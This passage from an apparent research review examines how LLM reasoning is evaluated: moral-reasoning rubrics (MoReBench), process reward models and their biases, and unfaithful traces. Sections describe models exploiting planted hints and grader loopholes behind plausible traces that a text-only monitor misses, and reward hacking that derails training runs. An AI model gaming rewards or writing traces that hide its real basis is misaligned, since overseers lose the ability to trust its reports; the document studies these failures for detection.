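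For most closed models, only a summary of the reasoning trace was available. A summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning contains lines such as "I'm now analyzing the impact of the AI on various stakeholders", which describe the analysis without giving it. The model scored lowest of the 14 on identifying considerations and on logical process, but this may largely reflect what the summaries left out.

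### Whether MoReBench underrates models

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that MoReBench's low scores have more to do with the test than with the models. They scored the models' responses instead of the models' reasoning traces, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first out of 13.

Their main objection is that a good response to a dilemma selects some considerations and organizes them into an argument, rather than trying to list everything relevant. The philosophers' task, however, was to write down whatever a good response should contain. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models that task and used the same judge model to measure how much of each human rubric the model's rubric covered.

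| Model | Its rubric's coverage of the human rubric | Its response's score on the human rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

On these 100 dilemmas, every model covered far more of the human rubric when it wrote its own rubric. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify most of the considerations that matter to philosophers.

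That may be true, but the test looks too easy to establish much. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The dilemmas also supply some of the considerations themselves. The Himalayan one mentions the grant funding, the researchers' reputations, and the possible medical benefits, all of which reappear in the human rubric. The result also depends on how generously one matches the criteria. When Zhu and Lazar compared rubrics using embeddings, 46.5% of the distinct points in the human rubrics had no close counterpart in the models' rubrics. They rightly warn that embeddings are a crude way to compare moral considerations, but the difference between that figure and the coverage in the table is large.

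For the rest of the study, 13 models wrote rubrics for all 500 public dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar compared rubrics from 11 of the models with the philosophers' rubrics on 100 dilemmas, looking for points that only one side had made. They chose the dilemmas where the human rubrics seemed to contain the most unique points. Even so, they found 5,748 points that only a model had made and 2,542 that only the philosophers had made, or about five and two per model rubric.

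Many of the models' extra points are about how to reason well in general, for example by connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Zhu and Lazar put 2,559 of them in a category called "practical wisdom or framing", and concede that some of these may not be substantive moral considerations. Leaving out that category on both sides reduces the ratio from 2.3 to 1.6. The two sides are nearly equal on points about consequences, harms and benefits, with 917 for the philosophers and 878 for the models.

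The wording of the human criteria also had problems. In one dilemma, a student wants to take a German shepherd to college. A human criterion asks whether the response "honestly assesses" if a small dormitory room is a "suitable and humane" environment for the dog. A model's criterion asks whether the response considers the dog's welfare and whether campus life would suit it. The judge decided that the same response failed the human criterion but met the model's. Across 5,181 such pairs, responses met 81.4% of the human criteria and 89.4% of the models' versions.

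Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should be general enough for most good responses to meet it. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite every criterion that did not meet this standard, with Gemini 3.1 Pro checking the changes. They rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of the 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The rise alone is weak evidence that the models reason well, because broader criteria are easier to meet. The new rubrics also barely separate strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9.

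The better evidence is that many criteria seem to break MoReBench's own rule. Zhu and Lazar asked three judge models to apply the rule to human and model-written criteria, and each passed a smaller share of the human ones. All three judges failed the same 24% of the human criteria and the same 6% of the model-written ones. The judges may favour model-written text, so even 24% could be too high, but it is a more cautious estimate than 44%. The instructions may have contributed to the problem, since they also tell experts to make each criterion "highly specific" to the case.

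So MoReBench's percentages don't show that models are bad at moral reasoning, because a sound response can miss many of the criteria. But Zhu and Lazar don't show that models are good at it either. A model that includes a consideration in a rubric can recognize it, but may not give it sensible weight when it has to decide. They also acknowledge that rubrics can't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the argument for it. The gap between a model's rubric and its response is still relevant to reasoning alignment, because it suggests that models often leave out considerations they can identify.

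### When a reason is missing from the human list

A good reason that the experts didn't list scores nothing on either measure, and under Rationale Consistency it also uses up one of the model's five places.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, two responses describe the moves of a video game character named Valencia Inferno. The annotators criticized the weaker response for getting the setting's name wrong, formatting its lists inconsistently and omitting a section. A model pointed out that this response also misspelled the character's name as "Valcia". The annotators would presumably have accepted this real error as a reason, but it wasn't on their list, so the model scored only 33%, for noticing the missing section.

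The same thing happens with moral reasons. In one MoReBench dilemma, a music journalist named Alex must decide whether to write a tribute to a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. According to Zhu and Lazar, only the philosophers mentioned that the other band members may be blameless and that another journalist might write the piece anyway. Only GPT-5.4 mentioned that Alex's lifelong love of the band could bias the decision. These are all sensible points, and it would be strange to call either side's reasoning faulty for missing the points the other raised.

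Experts also disagree with each other, and a single list has to hide this somehow. In HelpSteer3, several annotators' comments go into one list, and GPT-5 has instructions to ignore statements that conflict. In the Thatcher example, one annotator said that the first reply correctly named Geoffrey Howe, while another complained that it failed to point out the user's mistake about the name. GPT-5 left both comments out of the list. The reply did in fact say "Geoffrey Howe, not Geoffrey Hurd", so the first annotator had a point. DeepSeek-R1 also praised the reply for addressing the confusion over the name, and received no credit. (It scored 0% overall and preferred the wrong reply, so this wasn't its only problem.)

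For creative writing, Wang and colleagues removed the 41% of samples on which the three annotators disagreed, leaving 207 of 350. (In an appendix, they say instead that they resolved disagreements through review and aggregation rules.) Removing these samples makes the remaining lists more reliable, but the scores then apply only to cases where people agree, so a model could score well and still handle contested cases badly.

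MoReBench handles disagreement by having a second expert review the first one's rubric. The reviewer can add, edit or remove criteria, and is instructed to remove any that assume moral claims a substantial portion of moral philosophers reject. This guards against one person's idiosyncrasies, but it doesn't measure how much two experts would agree if they worked separately. A companion set of 150 scenarios, MoReBench-Theory, avoids some of the disagreement by specifying which moral theory experts and models should use. Models averaged 66% on Kantian ethics and 65% on utilitarianism, but only 57% on a form of contractarianism, which bases morality on what self-interested people would agree to.

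Chiu and colleagues also checked whether the rubrics favour one conclusion over another. For 30 dilemmas, two groups of experts wrote high-quality arguments of about 500 words for opposite conclusions. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, and the difference was not statistically significant. The sample is small, but this is good evidence against a strong bias towards either side.

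The same scores provide a rough human baseline. If they are on a scale from 0 to 1, the experts' best arguments satisfied a little over half of the weighted criteria. If they follow the printed equation, which starts at −1, those arguments satisfied about three quarters. Either way, trained philosophers who were trying to be thorough left out much of what other philosophers had listed. The comparison with the models is loose because the experts were limited to 500 words and the models weren't, but good reasoning can still score well below 100.

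Zhu and Lazar collected no new human judgments, so they can't say which of the models' extra points philosophers would accept. They recommend that future benchmarks give humans and models the same task and allow for more than one sound way to reason through a dilemma.

Two additions would make these scores much easier to interpret. A second expert could write an independent list, which would show how much overlap to expect between people. Researchers could also show experts the model's unmatched reasons and ask which ones they accept. An expert would probably accept the misspelling of Valencia as a reason and reject o3-mini's claim that an ad met the character limit because it said so.

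## Finding the step where the reasoning goes wrong

Experts can reasonably disagree about which considerations matter in a dilemma, but a step in a mathematical argument is usually either right or wrong. A diagnostic can therefore check a trace step by step for the first error. The usual tool is a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step. PRMs can also supply training rewards, and any scoring errors then carry over into those rewards.

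### Where step labels come from

A PRM learns from traces whose steps already have labels. These can come from people, from sampled continuations or from judge models.

Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for ambiguous cases, such as a step that is technically valid but unhelpful. The dataset, PRM800K, covers about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labels stop at the first wrong step, so labelers only had to find the first mistake in a flawed solution.

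Because labels are expensive, Lightman and colleagues chose to label solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current PRM. These are useful because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step. But the dataset probably contains few solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, since this method passes over them.

Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, replaces the human labels with sampling, as Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. A model writes k continuations from the end of step t, and a program checks their final answers. The estimate for the step is

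share of successes at step t = (continuations that reach the right answer) / k

Suppose a model writes eight continuations from the end of step 2, and six reach the right answer. It then writes eight from the end of step 3, and only one does. The share of correct answers fell from 0.75 to 0.125, so step 3 probably contains a mistake.

Eight samples give only a rough estimate. If the true chance of success were one half at both points, the number of successes would still fall by three or more about 10% of the time. A fall of five, as in the example, would happen about 1% of the time.

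More samples would fix that, but not the main problem, which is that the share measures the chance of success rather than validity. In the trace that calls 91 composite because its digits add up to 10, nearly every continuation of that step will conclude that 91 is not prime, so the invalid step will get a share close to 1. The statement that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 91 is true, but it will get a low share if the model tends to conclude from it that 91 is prime. The share also depends on which model writes the continuations, because a strong model can recover from a mistake that a weak one can't.

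Finding the faulty step matters most where bad reasoning can easily reach the right answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that answers and reasoning very rarely differed in correctness on MATH-500, a set of competition problems where a wrong method seldom produces the right number. But when models had to pick the better of two responses, a task where a random guess is right half the time, they often gave the right verdict with a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

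Some reward methods seem to favor correct answers over valid reasoning. In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026), human raters judged the steps of a set of traces with the help of arithmetic checkers and code execution. Existing rewards correlated much more strongly with whether the final answer was correct than with those judgments, and lucky guesses received about as much reward as sound solutions.

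A judge model can instead read a trace and label its steps directly. This at least targets validity, but the labels will include the judge's mistakes. Developers can reduce these mistakes by keeping only labels on which several methods agree. Gan and colleagues report that the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM team used this consensus filtering to improve the automatic labels for its widely used 2025 PRM.

Good labels are still scarce. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) describes existing datasets as expensive, prone to annotation errors and mostly limited to mathematics.

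### How a PRM learns from the labels

A standard PRM reads the question and the trace up to step t, and outputs a probability q_t that the reasoning is valid so far. If the label y_t is 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one, the training loss over n labelled steps is

L = −(1/n) Σ [y_t log q_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − q_t)]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each step. If the PRM gives a step 0.9, that step adds −log 0.9, or about 0.11, to the total when it is valid, and −log 0.1, or about 2.30, when it is invalid. Training adjusts the PRM to reduce this total.

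To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities, which gives the PRM's probability that every step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.60. If one step drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.06. The product also penalizes length. For example, twenty steps at 0.95 give a score of only 0.36.

Gan and colleagues object that this approach treats each step's prediction as a separate problem, and that labels which stop at the first error leave out what happens next. A model may notice its mistake and correct it. Their own method therefore estimates two probabilities for each step: α_t, that it breaks a valid argument, and β_t, that it repairs a broken one. The probability v_t that the current argument is valid is then

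v_t = v_(t−1) × (1 − α_t) + (1 − v_(t−1)) × β_t

Suppose an argument's probability of validity starts at 1 and falls to 0.2 at the third step, which has a break probability of 0.8. If a later step has a repair probability of 0.7 and a break probability of 0, the probability of validity rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76.

Because the last value depends on all the earlier ones, the method can also learn from solutions where only the final answer is labeled. This makes training data much easier to collect, but it brings back some of the problems of judging reasoning by its outcome. Gan and colleagues reduce these problems by using answers that a judge model has filtered.

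### Testing whether a model can find the first error

ProcessBench is a common test of how well models locate errors. Given a worked solution, the model must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there isn't one. The problems range from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics.

The test measures how often the model finds the exact first error in a flawed solution (a) and how often it recognizes that a correct solution has no errors (b). The F1 score combines them as 2ab/(a + b). A model that never reports an error gets 100% on correct solutions and 0% on flawed ones, so its F1 score is 0.

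*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares its new PRM with older ones. The table gives averages over the four problem sets in ProcessBench. All the models are PRMs except o1-mini, a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024.

| Model | First error found | Correct solutions recognized | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 82% | 95% | 87.9 |
| GPRM-14B | 69% | 84% | 75.8 |
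| GPRM-4B | 67% | 84% | 74.3 |
| GenPRM-7B | 67% | 84% | 74.3 |
| R-PRM-7B-DPO | 65% | 77% | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 42% | 90% | 56.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 20% | 79% | 31.5 |

Math-Shepherd's PRM found the first error in only a fifth of flawed solutions. This is expected if its labels measure whether a step leads to the correct answer instead of whether the step is valid. But the PRMs also started from different base models, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

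Zhang and colleagues claim a lead of 5.4 points over strong baselines on ProcessBench, but that is the gap between their 14-billion-parameter model and one baseline, R-PRM-7B-DPO. GenPRM-7B is only 1.5 points behind the larger GPRM and level with the smaller one. The comparison also omits Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which averages about 73 in another group's 2026 results.

The general model o1-mini beats every PRM in the table by at least 12 points. It's probably much larger than they are, and it might be too expensive for scoring millions of steps. But for diagnosis alone, a good general model may be the better choice. The comparison includes no general model released after 2024, so it is little evidence of how well the best current models would do.

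### Over-crediting wrong steps

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) find in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that many PRMs give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. On PRMBench, another test of step-level judgments, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 69.3% of wrong steps but rejected only 4.3% of correct ones.

They attribute this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout, but 73.1% of the steps are correct, so the loss favours high scores. A PRM that couldn't distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones would minimise its loss by scoring every step 0.731, and a cut-off of 0.5 would then accept every step.

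The bias isn't universal. In the same comparison, GenPRM-7B, which writes an analysis before judging a step, accepted only 26% of wrong steps but rejected 48% of correct ones.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting bad reasoning does more harm than rejecting good reasoning. Suppose half of a model's solutions are sound, and a checker passes all of those and half of the unsound ones. A third of the solutions that pass will then be unsound, however many are sampled. A checker that rejects some sound solutions but never passes unsound ones only makes the search longer. The argument assumes that the checker only accepts or rejects. PRM scores are graded, so a PRM could still rank the sound solutions above the unsound ones it accepts.

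Their remedy, PRISM, trains a PRM on pairs of possible next steps that follow the same partial solution. If r₊ is the score of the correct step and r₋ the score of the wrong one, the loss is

L = −log σ(r₊ − r₋)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the PRM learns to rank the steps and not to judge each one alone.

PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. Agrawal and colleagues raised the total to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps. They then dropped pairs in which the PRM already scored the wrong step above the correct one, because these tend to be too difficult to learn from reliably. Dropping them may help training, but it also removes the clearest cases of over-crediting.

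PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. Greater strictness doesn't fully explain the change, because PRISM also had a better balance between the two errors when Agrawal and colleagues varied the cut-off. Adding the extra examples without changing the loss only reduced the acceptance rate for wrong steps to 67%.

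Even so, the improved PRM accepts nearly half of all wrong steps. Some of the extra rejections may come from the added pairs, since a later step can be true but premature. A PRM trained to reject such steps might learn to penalize a trace for skipping ahead, which is more a fault of presentation than of logic.

The results on ProcessBench are also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. On the MATH problems, PRISM raised the share of first errors found from 67.0% to 72.6%, but the share of correct solutions recognized fell from 91.1% to 82.0%, so the F1 score slipped from 77.2 to 77.0. By the last stage of training, F1 had risen on only one of the four problem sets, by 0.6 points.

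### Traces unlike the training data

PRMs can also fail on traces unlike those they were trained on. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov et al., 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on four ordinary mathematics models and three reasoning models, which write long traces that often check and reconsider earlier steps. At each step, the model wrote five possible continuations and the PRM chose which to keep.

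This raised the accuracy of some of the ordinary models by more than 70% in relative terms. It didn't help the reasoning models, and in the worst case it reduced accuracy by 14%.

Dontsov and colleagues attribute this to the PRM relying on superficial style. They identified 50 features (patterns of internal activity) in the PRM that responded more strongly to reasoning models' traces than to ordinary ones. Of these, 40 responded to formatting, such as white space, punctuation and unusual characters, and only 10 to mathematical content.

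The features are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Dontsov and colleagues selected them because they distinguish the two kinds of trace, not because they affect the score. The traces differ in formatting, so it's unsurprising that many of the features track it. To show that the PRM relies on these features, researchers would need to change a trace's formatting, or switch off the features, and see whether the score changes.

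A linear model using only the activity in the PRM's second layer could explain over 60% of the variation in the PRM's scores for reasoning models' steps. For ordinary traces, a linear model could explain almost none of the variation until later layers. Early layers usually carry simple features of the text, so this suggests that the PRM judges the unfamiliar traces from reasoning models more superficially.

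The selection method could also be at fault. A reasoning model may need to try an idea, question it and go back. If the PRM gives higher scores to confident, tidy paragraphs, selection will remove the doubts that would have led to the right answer. The study covers one PRM and three reasoning models, and it didn't test whether training a PRM on reasoning models' traces would solve the problem.

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern. People who use PRMs in training assume that the scores stay reliable when a trace's structure changes but its final answer doesn't. The reasoning models' results give some reason to doubt that assumption.

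### Using earlier judgments and later steps

GPRM judges each step using the full reasoning trace and its own judgments of the earlier steps. It can therefore account for a reasoning model trying an idea and later abandoning it, which a PRM can't do if its input stops before the correction.

For each step, it writes a short analysis under four headings: whether the step fits what came before, whether later steps use it reasonably, whether it is valid in itself, and whether it still helps answer the question. It then labels the step correct or incorrect and includes that label in the input for the next step.

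Zhang and colleagues tested what each kind of information adds, using the 4-billion-parameter model before its final stage of training.

| Version | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| Without earlier judgments | 61.1 | 69.8 |
| Without later steps | 56.3 | 71.6 |
| Without either | 57.0 | 66.2 |

Later steps help a lot in finding the first error but make little difference on PRMBench. In a separate analysis, adding them cut the share of cases where the model pointed to the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. Judgments of earlier steps help on both benchmarks, although a wrong one could mislead the model about the remaining steps.

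A PRM that sees how a trace ends may learn to judge each step by whether the final answer is right. GPRM's training data may encourage this. PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so Zhang and colleagues had a model continue each flawed trace, and kept only continuations with wrong final answers. In those examples, a wrong step always leads to a wrong answer. Judging steps by the final answer would work on most errors, but it would miss the digit-sum rule, which is wrong but leads to a right answer.

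Reading ahead also takes more computation when a PRM guides a model that is still writing. GPRM needs a complete continuation of each candidate step before it can judge that step, which increased the number of tokens by about 72%. GPRM seems well suited to traces with false starts, but Zhang and colleagues tested its guidance on an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It is still unknown whether GPRM would avoid the losses that Dontsov and colleagues found.

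### When the written trace is not the computation

Even a perfect PRM would score only the text, so, like the Alignment Score and Rationale Consistency, it couldn't show whether the written steps produced the answer.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) examines how often a correct answer comes with an invalid trace. If the written steps don't lead to the answer, they can't be a complete and accurate account of how the model got there. The study uses iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems. In one problem, the model has to work out how many organs a salt marsh has from facts about its manatees and their glands. The generator records which quantities each calculation needs, so a program can check every step of a trace without a judge model.

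They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on valid traces for problems that need up to 15 operations, then tested the models on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths.

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 31.6% |

The traces became less reliable as the problems grew longer than the ones in training, even though nothing in the training encouraged the models to hide anything. The models were trained only on valid traces, and no monitor checked for bad ones.

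At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. About half of these traces had no arithmetic or formatting errors but failed because a step used the wrong quantity or a name that wasn't in the problem. In the manatee problem, for example, each marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands, so a step that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands still gets the right total. Most of the other traces failed because the program couldn't parse them, which is weaker evidence of bad reasoning.

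The 31.6% figure probably doesn't carry over to ordinary mathematics. All the arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23, so there are only 23 possible answers, and always answering 0 is right about 15% of the time. Bad reasoning is therefore much more likely to reach the right answer there than on MATH-500. Puduppully and colleagues also warn against extrapolating from such small models to the most capable ones.

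In another experiment, they scrambled the words in roughly the first tenth of the sentences in each training trace. The resulting models reproduced the scrambled text, so none of their traces was valid. Yet these models answered 60% of the 23-operation problems correctly, compared with 58% for models trained on clean traces and 18% for models trained to answer without a trace. The traces evidently helped the models even though the openings made no sense to a reader.

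A model may have done useful work even if its trace is invalid, and it may not have followed its trace even if the trace is valid. Puduppully and colleagues state that they didn't measure whether traces record the underlying computation.

### Committing to an answer too early

Evidence about the model's computation has to come from something besides the text. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026, a different group from the one that developed GPRM) interrupt a trace after each step, make the model answer immediately, and measure the entropy of its next-token probabilities. Low entropy means the model has largely settled on how its answer begins. If it settles long before the reasoning supports an answer, the rest of the trace may be a justification for a choice it has already made.

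They tested this by giving models with 3 to 4 billion parameters a shortcut. Some prompts included the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by the correct answer. In other cases, the models learned during training that the question's index number was the answer, or that the grader would also accept any number divisible by 5. A trace counted as using the shortcut if its answer passed with the shortcut in place but failed without it.

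The models tended to commit earlier when they used a shortcut. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, the method's F1 scores for detecting shortcuts ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, depending on the type of shortcut. GPT-4o, which read only the text of the traces, scored between 0.60 and 0.64. This is good evidence that a reader can miss a shortcut when the trace is plausible, though GPT-4o is old by 2026 standards and a stronger model might detect more of them.

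Detection was harder for code. For the same model, when the prompt gave away the answer, a randomly chosen shortcut trace looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one only 64% of the time, against 50% by chance. Zhang and colleagues think this is because code answers are longer, which makes it harder to estimate how far the model has settled on one.

A model can commit to an answer early without taking a shortcut. For example, one that has learned that 91 is 7 times 13 could settle on "not prime" before writing anything, and its explanation would still be sound. Zhang and colleagues used difficult mathematics questions, where early commitment without a shortcut is less likely. A model could also reach an answer slowly through invalid steps, so late commitment doesn't prove that the reasoning is good.

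The method can therefore suggest when a model settled on its answer, but not why. It also requires the model's output probabilities, which many users of commercial models can't access. A PRM needs only the text. It can identify invalid steps, with some errors, but it can't show whether the model depended on them.

Correctness is also only one of the three standards for human-preferred reasoning. An ideal PRM would mark every step of the proof about 91 that uses Fermat's little theorem as correct.

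## Whether finding a fault is distinct from correcting it

A score that detects faults in reasoning can also help correct them. Developers can use it to choose the best of several traces or as a reward in training. One could conclude that diagnosis and correction are a single task, and that a better diagnostic will always lead to better correction.

The opposing view is that correcting a fault requires more than finding it. Suppose a PRM rightly marks the digit-sum rule as an error. That completes the diagnosis, but if every other sampled trace concludes that 91 is prime, there is no sound trace to select. Training could still make the model less likely to use the rule, but only if the algorithm penalizes the tokens that state it and not the sound ones around them. The PRM would also have to keep detecting bad steps as the model learned to write different ones.

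The evidence mostly favours the second view. One score can often be used for both tasks, but how well it works for finding faults is a poor guide to how well it works for correcting them.

### Selecting a chain by its Alignment Score

Selecting among a model's reasoning chains is the simplest correction because it leaves the model unchanged. Wang and colleagues tried this with the Alignment Score, which compares the structure of a chain with that of a reference. They had each model write several chains for the same three-hop question and took the answer from the highest-scoring chain. Compared with majority voting, which takes the most common answer among the chains, selection raised the Alignment Score by an average of 7.99 points and accuracy by an average of 0.57 percentage points.

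Choosing the chain with the highest Alignment Score raises the average score whenever the chains differ in score, whatever the score measures. Similarly, keeping the highest of five dice rolls raises the average from 3.5 to 5.4 without making the dice any better. The 7.99-point rise therefore shows only that a model's chains differ in score, so the evidence that selection helps has to come from accuracy.

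| Model | Single chain | Majority vote | Highest Alignment Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 23.02% | 23.07% | 25.21% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 59.75% | 61.39% | 61.78% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.58% | 76.91% | 75.81% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.59% | 77.71% | 76.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.93% | 88.16% | 89.92% |
| GPT-4o | 92.68% | 93.02% | 94.59% |
| o1 | 96.12% | 93.61% | 94.92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.88% | 96.36% | 96.53% |

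Selection by Alignment Score beat majority voting for six of the eight models. The paper's text also lists Qwen2.5-3B as an improvement, but its figures show a loss of 1.71 points. The average gain of 0.57 points is small, equal to about one and a half questions if each run used all 256 three-hop questions.

SC-Align, another of the paper's methods, picks only from the chains that gave the majority answer, so it must give the same answer as majority voting unless the vote is tied. Yet its accuracy was 0.38 points higher on average, and 1.21 points higher for o1. Tied votes or separate samples presumably explain this, and either could also account for much of the 0.57-point difference.

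For o1 and DeepSeek-R1, selection did worse than a single ordinary chain, by 1.20 and 2.35 points. Majority voting did even worse, which is surprising for models that nearly always answer correctly. The single chains may have had an advantage, because Wang and colleagues generated multiple chains at a higher temperature, at least for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which makes outputs more varied and can make them less accurate. Still, these figures suggest that keeping an ordinary answer from o1 would have been more accurate than selecting from several chains.

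In a later test, selection raised GPT-5's Alignment Score by almost 9 points over majority voting, but accuracy was about a point lower (95.84% against 96.81%).

Wang and colleagues interpret the gains as an "empirical coupling" between the score and correct answers. They also argue that chains likely to be correct are naturally better aligned, because picking from the majority gave high Alignment Scores. But that method keeps the highest-scoring chain in the majority, so its scores would have risen even if correct chains were no better aligned. A more direct test would compare the scores of right and wrong chains for the same question.

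Selecting the chain with the fewest thematic shifts was on average 0.41 points less accurate than majority voting, and selecting the one with the fewest redundant steps was 0.88 points less accurate. So the chain with the fewest apparent faults isn't necessarily the best one.

### Finding errors and choosing answers

PRMs allow a more direct comparison because researchers have tested the same PRMs on both tasks. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct write eight solutions to each problem in three mathematics benchmarks. Each PRM then chose one solution per problem.

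The table lists their results beside average F1 scores for finding the first error on ProcessBench. The F1 scores come from several papers, so they are only roughly comparable.

| PRM | First-error F1 | Accuracy of the chosen solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 31.5 | 60.4% |
| Unsupervised PRM | 48.4 | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | about 73 | 60.6% |

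The PRM that is best at finding errors scores more than twice as high on that task as the worst, but the accuracy of their choices differs by only 0.2 points. Across all ten PRMs in the study, including six not shown here, this accuracy ranged from 60.0% to 60.8%.

This makes sense because a PRM can rank the best solution first without locating exactly where the others went wrong. Gadetsky and colleagues scored each solution by its last step, so a PRM that detected an error two steps late could still reject the solution.

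The test may also not be sensitive enough to distinguish the PRMs. At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 69.1% of the problems, so every PRM missed many correct solutions. The comparison has no random-choice baseline, which would show how much any of the PRMs helped.

The unsupervised PRM is useful here because it can be compared with a supervised PRM that started from the same model and learned from the same traces, but with PRM800K's human labels. Gadetsky and colleagues trained the unsupervised PRM without human step labels or known answers. They gave a language model a batch of traces with a possible first error marked in each, and used the probabilities the model assigned to those marks as the training signal.

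The two PRMs were almost equally good at selection, with 60.1% for the unsupervised one and 60.0% for its supervised twin, but they behaved very differently as rewards. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the supervised twin's scores, reward hacking ruined the run in fewer than 50 iterations. With the unsupervised PRM, training finished without any sign of hacking. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained instead, hacking set in before the end with both PRMs.

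Gadetsky and colleagues haven't fully explained the difference, but their results show that two scores can be equally useful for choosing among finished solutions and still differ greatly as training rewards. Selection only involves solutions the model already writes, while training changes what it writes.

### Repairing a faulty trace

Repair is more demanding than selection because it requires writing a better step. In 2023, Tyen and colleagues reported that language models were poor at finding reasoning errors but could fix them once told where they were. This is evidence that the two skills are separate, and finding errors was harder for those models.

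The first half of that result is out of date. By 2024, o1-mini could find the first error in most of the flawed solutions in ProcessBench. But ProcessBench doesn't require models to correct the error, so a high score doesn't show that they can.

Telling a model where an error is also tells it that there is one. Without this information, a model reviewing its own work has to decide whether to change anything, and may replace a correct step with a wrong one. Using a PRM that often rejects correct steps to guide corrections could therefore do harm, even if it found most of the real errors.

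Models can also judge a text by standards they don't follow when writing one. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, studied this in summaries of Reddit posts. Summaries aren't reasoning traces, but the comparison is close to the one at issue here. They measured how strongly features such as length, fluency and faithfulness to the post's intent influenced people's preferences, then ranked the features by influence. They did the same for models in two roles:

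- As judges, the models chose the better of two summaries.
- As writers, they produced summaries meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5. A feature counted as important to the model if it increased with the intended score.

GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the human ranking when it judged summaries, but only 0.16 when it wrote them. It almost always made the summaries with higher intended scores longer, while people cared most about whether a summary kept the intent of the post. Asking for a deliberately mediocre summary is artificial, but the summaries meant to deserve a 5 most resembled the models' ordinary output.

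Oh and colleagues then tested whether the judge's feedback could help the writer model. For each of 100 posts, the writer model produced two summaries, and GPT-4o chose the better one and explained why. The writer model then used this feedback to produce an improved version. For comparison, it also revised its summaries in two ways that used no feedback.

When GPT-4o was the writer, its revisions after feedback had a correlation of 0.45 with human priorities. Without feedback, the correlations were −0.07 and −0.29, so its revisions tended to go against those priorities. Two other writers also did better with feedback, although their correlations were only 0.20 and 0.16.

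This is some of the best evidence for treating diagnosis and correction as continuous. GPT-4o could act on its own criticism after being asked for it separately. But the correlations measure whether revisions changed the features people care about, not whether people preferred the revised summaries.

Telling a judge model about a diagnosed weakness also helped a little. In another test, Oh and colleagues named and explained a factor on which the judge's priorities differed sharply from people's. One model's agreement with human verdicts rose from 52.9% to 57.8%, and another's from 65.1% to 66.4%. With 200 comparisons per model, that is about ten more matching verdicts for the first model and three for the second. Guidance about a randomly chosen factor made almost no difference.

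### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

A third way to use a diagnostic is to train a model on it, but the model can fail to learn some of what the diagnostic captures. Oh and colleagues found that two reward models were closer to human priorities than the language models trained on their scores. The reward models' priorities therefore can't fully explain why the language models' priorities differ from people's.

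One possible reason is that a reward model needs more than accuracy to train a language model well. Accuracy usually means the share of output pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) shows that the speed of learning depends on how far apart the rewards are, which accuracy doesn't measure.

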